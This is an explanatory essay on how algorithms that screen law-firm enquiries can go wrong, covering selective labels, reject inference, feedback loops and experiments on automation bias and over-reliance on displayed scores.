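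Calibration doesn't turn a prediction of lawyers' decisions into a prediction of success. Retired people lose no earnings when an injury keeps them at home, so their claims are often small, and lawyers may reject them even when they would succeed. If lawyers accept 10 of every 100 such claims but 40 would succeed, a calibrated model of the lawyers' decisions gives them a score of 10 per cent. That score correctly predicts acceptance, but a lawyer who reads it as the chance of success will underestimate that chance by 30 percentage points.

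Lawyers also decline cases for different reasons. A claim may have no evidence of negligence, or it may be sound but worth too little or arrive when the team is full. Unless the firm records the reason, all declined cases get the same label, and the model learns to treat sound, low-value claims like claims with no evidence of negligence.

Fletchers and its partner have described SIDSS in both ways. In the University of Liverpool's sponsored article, Dan Taylor says that lawyers can tell callers their "chances of success within minutes", but also that the algorithm cross-references the firm's past decisions. The university says the researchers could test their software on real cases to see whether it reached similar outcomes to human lawyers. This suggests that the labels were lawyers' decisions. If so, a 12 per cent chance of success would mean that the firm takes on 12 per cent of cases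 like the caller's.

Decisions are available much sooner than outcomes, and they can reflect things that a recorded outcome misses. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-protection hotline where call workers decide which reports need a home visit. Models already in use for this task predict whether a child will later go into foster care. Call workers also worried about children who would probably stay with their families but still needed help, and a model trained to predict foster care missed some of that risk.

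De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model on the workers' decisions where the workers seemed to agree, and on outcomes elsewhere. Only one worker had assessed each report, so the researchers had to infer agreement. They counted workers as agreeing about a kind of case if a second model predicted their decisions with high confidence and that confidence didn't depend on one or two workers' past choices. Training on this mix of decisions and outcomes significantly improved precision on the high-risk cases that the foster-care label missed. However, the researchers warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. For example, lawyers at a firm who all wrongly believed that dental claims never pay would easily meet this test for agreement.

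### The Liverpool experiment

The 2018 experiment by Bevan and colleagues is the most detailed public test of a model that screens a law firm's enquiries. It used 40,000 accident claims from a four-year period. Each record contained a statement from a telephone interview, a shorter summary and a label for whether the case was accepted, which most were not. The paper doesn't name the source of the claims. It also doesn't report how the accepted cases ended, so all its methods predict whether a case would be accepted, not how it would end.

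Bevan and colleagues compared five methods. The first used two fixed rules, which rejected any claim with an overseas element and any claim close to its legal time limit. The program judged the time limit from the most recent date in the caller's statement. The second method was a single logistic regression on word counts from the interviews. The researchers also tried other algorithms and found little difference between them. The third method sorted the claims into five clusters by topic and trained a separate logistic regression for each. The last two methods added the fixed rules to the single model and to the clustered one.

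They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the claims into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. The most confident tenth at each end became the "definite accepts" and "definite rejects". For the single logistic regression, the results per 1,000 enquiries were roughly these:

| Model's answer | Enquiries | Lawyers had accepted | Lawyers had declined |
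|---|---|---|---|
| Definite reject | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| Definite accept | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Left for a person | 800 | not reported | not reported |

A firm that automatically accepted every "definite accept" would take on 55 claims its lawyers didn't want for every 45 they did. The rejections look much better, but partly because lawyers declined most claims anyway. If they declined 80 per cent, 100 claims picked at random would include 20 that they accepted. There would be 45 in 100 "definite accepts" and 6 in 100 rejections, so both predictions are useful to the firm.

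The paper also reports recall, the share of a class that a model finds, as 87.5 per cent for accepted claims and 62.8 per cent for declined ones. These recalls cover only the 200 claims the model decided and leave out the other 800. This follows from the counts, since about 45 claims are 87.5 per cent of 51 accepted ones, 94 are 62.8 per cent of 149 declined ones, and 51 and 149 add up to 200. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that the model catches seven-eighths of the good cases. If lawyers accepted 200 of the 1,000 claims, the model found 45 of those, or 22 per cent, wrongly rejected 6 and left about 150 for people to find.

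Used alone, the fixed rules were correct for 94.6 per cent of the claims they rejected, but they found only 4.1 per cent of all declined claims. Adding the rules to the single model raised the number of definite rejects to about 130 per 1,000, judging by the published figures, with almost no change in precision. Clustering made no significant difference, possibly because most claims fell into one broad cluster.

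The overseas rule shows how a business policy can end up in the labels. Somebody injured abroad may have a good claim, but lawyers avoid it because it costs more to pursue. A model trained on their decisions will give lower scores to callers who mention Spain, even without an explicit rule to do so.

Bevan and colleagues planned to add a confidence score and an explanation to each answer in later work. Their experiment therefore tested how well a model sorts claims, but not whether lawyers could rely on such a score.

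### What 91 per cent agreement is worth

Noah Milton's 91 per cent is the same kind of figure as the 94 in the table, so its usefulness also depends on the base rate. If Fletchers' lawyers turn away 85 per cent of enquiries, the model is useful but much less impressive than "91 per cent" sounds. It makes 9 mistakes in every hundred rejections, compared with 15 for rejecting every enquiry.

The firm also can't tell from this figure how many good cases it loses, because that depends on how many rejections the model recommends. Suppose lawyers would accept 150 of 1,000 enquiries.

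| Rejections the model recommends | Acceptable cases among them | Share of all 150 acceptable cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 6% |
| 500 | 45 | 30% |
| 800 | 72 | 48% |

The firm could truthfully advertise 91 per cent in every row. Fletchers has not published how many rejections its tool recommends, so the figure can't be compared with the Liverpool result for the most confident tenth.

The humans in Fletchers' comparison had the same information as the model, so the test can't reveal mistakes caused by flaws in that information. If nobody asked the joiner about the radiologist's note, the model and the human would both reject him, and their agreement would count as a success.

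Knowing how often two of the firm's lawyers agree would also help. If one lawyer confirms only 88 per cent of another's rejections, a model that reaches 91 per cent is doing as well as could reasonably be expected. If the lawyer confirms 98 per cent, the model is clearly worse than a second lawyer.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A firm could instead train its model on results, labelled "won" or "lost", but it would have labels only for the cases it accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have noticed something about them that isn't in the data.

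D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve.

Even a favourable decision doesn't always produce an outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a judge sets bail, release can also depend on whether the defendant can pay it. Similarly, a law firm may accept a case and then drop it after the expert's report, or the client may give up.

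*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that arise only after acceptance. If a rejected client goes to another firm and wins, the first firm never sees that outcome. If he gives up instead, there is no outcome, and one can only guess whether he would have won.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a firm distributes enquiries at random, and one lawyer accepts 300 in every 1,000 while a stricter colleague accepts 150. The firm takes the lenient lawyer's 300 cases and removes the 150 with the lowest scores. If the remaining 150 fail less often than the stricter colleague's 150, the model chooses cases better than she does. The firm still learns nothing about the 700 people whom even the lenient lawyer turned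 away, some of whom will have been wrongly rejected.

Selective labels also complicate Dawes's evidence for formulas. Dawes reports that an admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19 with lecturers' later ratings of the students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.48. But lecturers could rate only the students who got in. The committee had judged nearly all of those students favourably, so its judgements varied too little to correlate strongly with the ratings. This probably makes the committee look worse than it was, though it is hard to say by how much.

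### How a model can learn the opposite of the truth

A model trained only on accepted cases can also rank cases backwards. Suppose 1,000 callers give details that look weak on the form. Fifty of them also mention a letter of apology from the hospital, but the form has no field for it. Only those fifty would win. The lawyers hear about the letters and accept 45 of the fifty, along with 10 of the other 950.

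The firm now has 55 accepted cases with weak-looking forms, and 45 of them win. A model trained on these results scores weak-looking forms at 82 per cent, although only 5 per cent of all callers with such forms have a winning claim. If callers with strong-looking forms win 60 per cent of the time, the model ranks the weak forms above the strong ones.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this pattern in models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm some kinds of heart disease only with an invasive test, and they choose whom to test partly from symptoms and blood results that the models don't see. The researchers trained three models on tested patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed.

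AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Among tested patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for predicting death and other serious heart events within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, so the patients the models rated as safer were more likely to have such an event.

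Serious heart events are only a rough substitute for missed disease, so part of the drop could come from the change of outcome. But models trained on forms of the disease that show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which an ECG can miss, scored 0.310. This fits Schubert and colleagues' explanation. A law firm's model may likewise do well on accepted cases and still be worse than no model on the callers it is supposed to screen.

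### What lenders learned by approving loans at random

Banks have studied this problem for decades, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Their usual remedy is reject inference, which adds refused applicants to the training data with guessed labels. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters. Another, called parcelling, groups them by score and assumes each group would default somewhat more often than accepted borrowers with similar scores.

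Researchers can seldom check these guesses, but Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including some to people it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66 per cent went bad, compared with 39 per cent among the borrowers Monedo had chosen.

A model trained only on accepted borrowers had an AUROC of 0.798 on the random group. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter reduced this to 0.668, while parcelling raised it only slightly, to 0.804. Kozodoi and colleagues' method adds refused applicants selectively, leaving out those least like accepted borrowers and labelling only those with the highest and lowest scores. It reached 0.817 and cut the share of bad loans among the applicants it would approve from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent. They call the potential of reject inference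 modest.

A law firm could easily use the worst of these methods by accident. If it labels the claims it won as 1 and everything else in its database as 0, it records every caller it rejected as someone who would have lost.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success at estimating how good a model really is. Their method uses an existing score to give each refused applicant a probability of default, then randomly labels the applicant as defaulting or not according to that probability. It measures the model on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats the process many times, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, testing only on accepted borrowers gave an AUROC that was typically wrong by 0.12, and this method reduced the error to 0.01. In simulations, it worked better than ignoring the refused applicants, even when the starting probabilities were poor.

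Overrides make the problem harder. When a score alone decides, the lender can tell from its own data why each applicant is missing, but not when staff overrule the score because of facts nobody recorded. In the simulations, an older method that models the acceptance decision and the outcome together did better than the new one when staff overrode more than a fifth of decisions. Fletchers' lawyers are free to ignore their score, so the firm would need to record how often they do so and why.

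### When the score shapes its own training data

A firm that retrains its model on recent cases protects itself against changes in its enquiries, but the old score may already have influenced the decisions in those cases. Suppose lawyers working without a score would accept 30 of every 100 claims about missed fractures. The first model scores these claims at 30 per cent, below the cut-off, so the screen recommends rejection. If the lawyers then decline half the cases they would otherwise have accepted, the next model learns from 15 acceptances in every 100 and scores such claims at 15 per cent.

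The claims haven't changed, but the lawyers now agree with the recommendation 85 per cent of the time, up from 70. The score may stay where it is, or fall again if lawyers defer more readily to a lower score.

According to the Law Gazette's report on Milton's talk, the tool's reliability is improving all the time. Lawyers were already using the tool by then, so some of the 70,000 cases it could learn from may record decisions by lawyers who had seen a score. Fletchers has not said whether it separates those cases from the rest. The reported improvement could be partly real and partly a result of lawyers following the score.

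Training on results can also create a feedback loop. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example. There are two kinds of applicant, all of whom would succeed, but the model accepts only the kind that makes up a tenth of the total. It has a single adjustable weight, so raising the score of one kind lowers the score of the other. Because everyone it accepted succeeded, retraining on them raises their score as far as possible. The other nine-tenths end up with the lowest possible score.

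No real model is this crude, so the result shows only how bad the loop can get. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 rounds of applications, each time adding only the applicants it had accepted. The model gradually improved because it had more data, but it never caught up with a model that learned from every applicant's outcome. The share of bad loans among the people it accepted was on average six percentage points higher. A law firm that retrains this way might see its results improve year after year without noticing how much better they could have been.

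Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model on the worst plausible outcome for rejected applicants, within limits the firm considers realistic. In their lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as training on every applicant's actual outcome. The method depends on knowing those limits, and a firm that has never followed up a rejected client doesn't know them.

Past decisions can influence a language model's decisions without any retraining. A firm might include similar past cases in the model's instructions, alongside its written criteria. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with refund and insurance requests. They mostly chose requests on which one of the models wavered between approval and denial, and gave the models each request with three nearly identical past cases. Changing only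 the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 30 to 55 percentage points in three language models.

In one example, a customer wanted his money back after an update removed the online mode of a game he had bought. The model approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. The effect was much weaker, 9 points compared with 43, when the past cases were near-copies of some other request. Yao and colleagues did not test injury claims. If the result holds for those claims, one wrongful rejection could make the model more likely to reject a similar caller later.

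### Who is most likely to lose

People with small claims have the most obvious reason to worry. Taylor told Legal Futures that a low-value clinical negligence case can be as complex as a valuable one, and that the firm wanted to use AI to close this gap in the market. A model trained on old decisions could undermine that plan. If lawyers used to decline £15,000 claims because they took too many hours, the model will keep recommending rejection even after better software makes the work cheap enough to be worth doing.

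Unusual injuries are a problem for either kind of label. If the firm's lawyers have always turned away claims about surgical robots, a model trained on their decisions gives such claims a low score, and a model trained on results has no examples of them to learn from. A common correction for selective labels gives extra weight to the few accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such corrections generally fail if experts have rejected every case of a certain kind, because there are no accepted cases of that kind to weight.

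The Liverpool model used what people said on the phone. A caller who is in pain, speaks little English or has never heard the word "sepsis" provides less information. A lawyer reading the same transcript also lacks that information, so earlier callers like this may already be labelled "declined". Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for legal enquiries. A firm could start by comparing how often a second, longer phone call changes the decision for different groups of callers.

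### Finding the good claims in the rejected pile

The easiest step is to record why staff declined each case. They could choose from a short list of reasons that includes weak evidence, low value, too little time and no capacity. The firm could then train a model on the strength of the evidence alone and make its decision about money separately. Recording a reason takes a few seconds per case, although busy staff may click the first one on the list.

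A firm can also ring some of the people it rejected and ask what happened next. Five hundred half-hour calls would take 250 hours. The people who answer may not be typical, and someone who never found another solicitor can't say whether he would have won. Calling within a year is better than waiting for cases to finish, because people the firm wrongly rejected may still have time to claim.

Investigating a random sample of rejected cases gives much better evidence, but it is expensive. Suppose a firm declines 20,000 enquiries a year and fully investigates one in a hundred. At £3,000 each for medical records and an expert's opinion, that costs £600,000. If 10 of the 200 turn out to be good claims, the true rate is probably between 3 and 9 per cent, which would mean between about 500 and 1,800 good claims a year among the 20,000. With the fees and costs assumed earlier for the profit calculation,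 the 10 good claims would reduce the net cost to about £390,000. The firm could save more by making a longer phone call first and ordering records only for the callers whose cases remained in doubt.

Legal services have used random selection before. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied 207 people who phoned a student legal service at Harvard for help with unemployment benefit appeals. They chose at random whom to offer representation, then compared everyone's results, including those of people who got no offer.

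The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, according to the summary on LegalAidResearch, though a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Many claimants win such appeals anyway. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports that claimants across Massachusetts won, on average, 47 per cent of the appeals they had brought and 75 per cent of those brought by employers. A legal aid office might therefore want a model to predict how much difference its help would make, rather than what lawyers would decide or who would win. The distinction matters less in clinical negligence, where few people could pay for an expert or run a claim alone.

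The other remedy is for experienced lawyers to re-read a sample of rejected files without seeing the score or the original decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does something similar for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It uses ordinary measures of accuracy where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses, treated as imperfect, where it isn't.

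Lawyers who re-read a file may share the beliefs that led to the rejection. They will also miss the same facts if they see only the same phone summary, so they should at least be able to ring the client. If two lawyers each read the same 500 files and spent half an hour per file, the review would take 500 hours, a small part of the "tens of thousands" that Fletchers says its tool has saved.

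## Experiments on how people use a displayed score

Seeing a low score before opening a rejected file may change how a lawyer reads the file. Psychologists began to measure this kind of effect in flight simulators in the 1990s. Later experiments added confidence scores, professional participants and modern AI. These experiments have a great advantage over a law firm's own records because the researchers know the right answer to every case, including the ones people turn down.

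### The cockpit experiments

By the 1990s, computers in aircraft monitored the plane's systems and recommended actions to the crew. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without such a computer. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half of them had the computer. It was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments did better, and Aviation Today reported that their response rate was much higher.

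A related report, *Automation*, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. It concluded that having the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the errors of omission. When the aid worked properly, people who had it did modestly better than those who did not.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. If an aid raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 points when it fails, it improves accuracy overall only if it fails less than about 11 per cent of the time. A firm could do the same calculation for a confidence score, but it would first have to measure both effects on its own lawyers.

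In a companion study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission.

A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A lawyer has little reason to check a score that is nearly always right, and she will be out of practice when it is wrong.

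### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than humans overall (cited in Beck, Eckman and colleagues, *Bias in the Loop*, 2025). This effect, called algorithm aversion, may partly explain why the baseball experts whom Dawes and colleagues described made so little use of a rule that would have improved their guesses.

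Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Lawyers at a firm would mostly see the score's mistakes on cases they accepted, so they could come to distrust high scores while still trusting low ones, even though wrong low scores do more harm to clients. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

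### Counting over-reliance

Agreement with a machine is the easiest thing to measure, but it is not evidence of bias. A lawyer who agrees with a score that rejects a hopeless claim does no harm if he would have rejected the claim anyway. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 rejections, of which 90 are mistakes, and two reviewers each overturn 50 of the 1,000. Both agree with the model 95% of the time, even if one overturns only mistaken rejections and the other only correct ones.

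| | Mistakes corrected | Good rejections overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 45 | 130 |

Both reviewers agree with the model 95 per cent of the time. Reviewer A removes more than half of the model's errors, while Reviewer B does about as well as someone who overturned files at random. If Fletchers' overturn team usually agrees with SIDSS, it could therefore resemble either reviewer.

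A better method is to record each person's answer before and after they see the advice. If the first answer and the advice disagree and only one can be right, there are four possible results.

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |

Cases where the person already agreed with the advice don't belong in this table, because the advice gave the person no reason to switch answers. If both the person and the advice were wrong, the result is still an error, but the advice didn't cause it.

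When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A lawyer who puts a claim's chances at 60 per cent, sees a score of 20 and settles on 40 has given the score a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. A score based on the same phone call as the lawyer's estimate isn't independent, so averaging the two would reduce error less than averaging independent estimates.

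### A calibrated score that didn't improve decisions

The usual argument for displaying a confidence score is that people can follow the model when it is confident and use their own judgement when it isn't. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of this. Seventy-two people recruited online saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

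After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first and then chose whether to submit that or the model's. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these scores closely matched the true frequencies. Half the participants saw the model's answer before choosing, while the others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing that answer.

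People who saw the model's confidence score chose its answer more often overall than people who didn't, and the difference was concentrated in cases where the score was above 80 per cent. Without a score, people trusted the model about equally at every level of confidence. But the accuracy of the final answers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. On their own, participants were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model, which was more accurate at every level of confidence. People seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was very high, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, they were even less likely than the model to be right.

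A score of 55 per cent doesn't show whether the person would do better than the model on that case, even though it looks like a reason to override the model.

The experiment did give half the participants an advantage over the model. Their version of the model ignored marital status, and the researchers told them that they had this extra fact. Having it made no significant difference to how much they trusted the model, but the fact was of little use, because leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent. A lawyer who knows about the radiologist's note in the joiner's case has a much bigger advantage. The study was also small, with 36 people seeing a score and 36 not, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

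### Learning to read a misleading score

Zhang and colleagues used a well-calibrated model, which many firms won't have. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a badly calibrated one. Each of their 200 online participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, and its confidence score. The participant judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was.

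The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so nobody could work out the answer by looking. The AI was right half the time, and its score was the only useful information. Li and Steyvers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of score. The typical scores in this table are medians calculated from the settings they published.

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
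|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19 per cent, and they recognised 92 per cent of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If *c* is the score on the screen and *v* is the participant's belief that the AI is right, then

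log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the participant responds to the score. The participant mentally makes the same kind of correction as Platt scaling. After each trial, *b* changes by a learning rate times the difference between what happened and what the participant expected. Suppose a participant is 80 per cent sure that the overconfident AI is right, and it is wrong. The difference is then 0 − 0.8. The average learning rate for such mistakes is 0.46, so *b* falls by 0.37. Suppose also that *b* started at its average of 0.62. For an answer with a 50 per cent score, the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right would then fall from 65 to 56 per cent. The value of *w* changes in a similar way.

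With the average settings for the overconfident AI, a displayed score of 60 per cent produced a belief of about 70 per cent at the start and about 32 per cent by the fiftieth trial.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials. In the reversed-score group, 44 per cent were non-learners, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups. The non-learners ended up ignoring the score and hardly changed their minds after mistakes. A firm could create a similar problem by changing its display from "10%" to "reject, 90%", because a high number would then count against the case.

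The results from the other three groups offer law firms little reassurance, because participants learned whether the AI was right within seconds, 50 times in a row. A lawyer learns the outcomes of cases she accepts late, and seldom learns what happened to those she rejects. She could eventually discover that a score of 90 per cent is too high, but not that a score of 12 per cent is too low.

The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, with barely any overlap, so a participant who found the best cut-off could have been right 97 per cent of the time. In the Liverpool experiment, however, lawyers had declined more than half of the claims that the single model was most confident about accepting. Learning a cut-off from such mixed results would take far more than 50 cases, even with immediate feedback.

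### When an expert and the machine disagree

A lawyer needs the score most when she disagrees with the model's answer, but a score that is calibrated overall can be badly wrong in those cases. For example, if a model gives each of 100 answers a score of 80 per cent and 80 of them are right, the score is calibrated across all 100, but the share of right answers among those she disagrees with may be far from 80 per cent.

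| | Cases | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agrees | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Expert disagrees | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The expert's disagreement is evidence that the model is wrong. If she defers to the model because the screen shows 80 per cent, she is treating an average over all 100 cases as if it applied to the 30 where she disagrees.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. When the people and the AIs disagreed, using the AIs' confidence to pick the right answer worked hardly better than chance. In one example, an AI answered "carbon" with 93 per cent confidence and was wrong, while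 another answered "nitrogen" with 87 per cent confidence and was right.

The teams with AI still did better than either the people or the AIs alone. They missed a correct suggestion in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7 per cent, so under-reliance was the more common mistake. Under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other was right. A lawyer who has already decided to reject a caller could be equally unlikely to change her mind once the score supports her decision.

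These players were skilled, motivated and able to discuss each answer. They also learned how their AI teammates performed as the games went on, and their errors in this part of the game fell from 28 to 18 per cent. The AIs ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the balance between the two mistakes might be different today.

### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

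The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But a pathologist's estimate also informs a decision, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues therefore checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold.

In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, people switched from the opposite side of the line to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and created 38, a net increase of nine wrong answers, even though the estimates had become more accurate on average. The same could happen at a firm that uses a cut-off, because a small change near the cut-off can alter a decision while a large change elsewhere may not.

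Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 new mistakes by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. However, wrong AI advice can only mislead somebody who would otherwise have been right. If 140 of the assessments met that condition, the rate among them would be 27 per cent. Some of the 38 mistakes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency. Nobody did the task twice without AI, so it isn't clear how often people would have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

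People made 19 of these mistakes with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but groups of 19 are too small to rule out chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more under the countdown. In a model of the final estimates, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. People with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

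A lawyer with two minutes per enquiry has more time than these pathologists had per image. But her time pressure lasts all day and comes from the number of files, and Rosbach and colleagues say a countdown may not reproduce pressure of that kind.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The latter were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft and had to identify it as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

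In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong recommendations, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, gives estimates about twice as high for the same decisions, at 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

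Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it may count people who had already given the right answer, and so had no reason to switch, as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 1,592 trials they report are roughly all the easy rounds with an AI adviser. There were 702 people with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in about 45 per cent of those rounds, which makes about 1,580.

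The difference between the groups in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots.

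Another result is relevant to what a firm tells its lawyers about a score. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the extensively tested advisers and 4.6 per cent of the time for the others, while members of the public responded almost the same way to both. The cadets' response was sensible, but it couldn't help them here because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

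### The effort of disagreeing

Following a score is often less work than overriding it. If a lawyer accepts a recommendation to reject a case, she can close the file, but if she disagrees, she has to investigate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants in a 2,784-person experiment were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

The original study, by Beck and colleagues, is less discouraging. Online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half the participants only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

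Having to type the right figure discouraged people from making both good and bad corrections. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. Accuracy was about the same in both groups after adjusting for other differences. Requiring this extra work would therefore suit a law firm poorly if it worries most about wrongly rejecting cases.

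Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, although research on algorithm aversion suggests that three early mistakes should damage trust. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference either. Scepticism of AI mattered more. Among people surveyed a week earlier, those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

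Participants corrected 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A lawyer reviewing an enquiry might likewise notice that somebody had typed 160 weeks off work instead of 16, yet miss a subtler reason why the score was wrong. But she knows the law, whereas these participants had only a short tutorial on the rules.

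### Experts doing their own work

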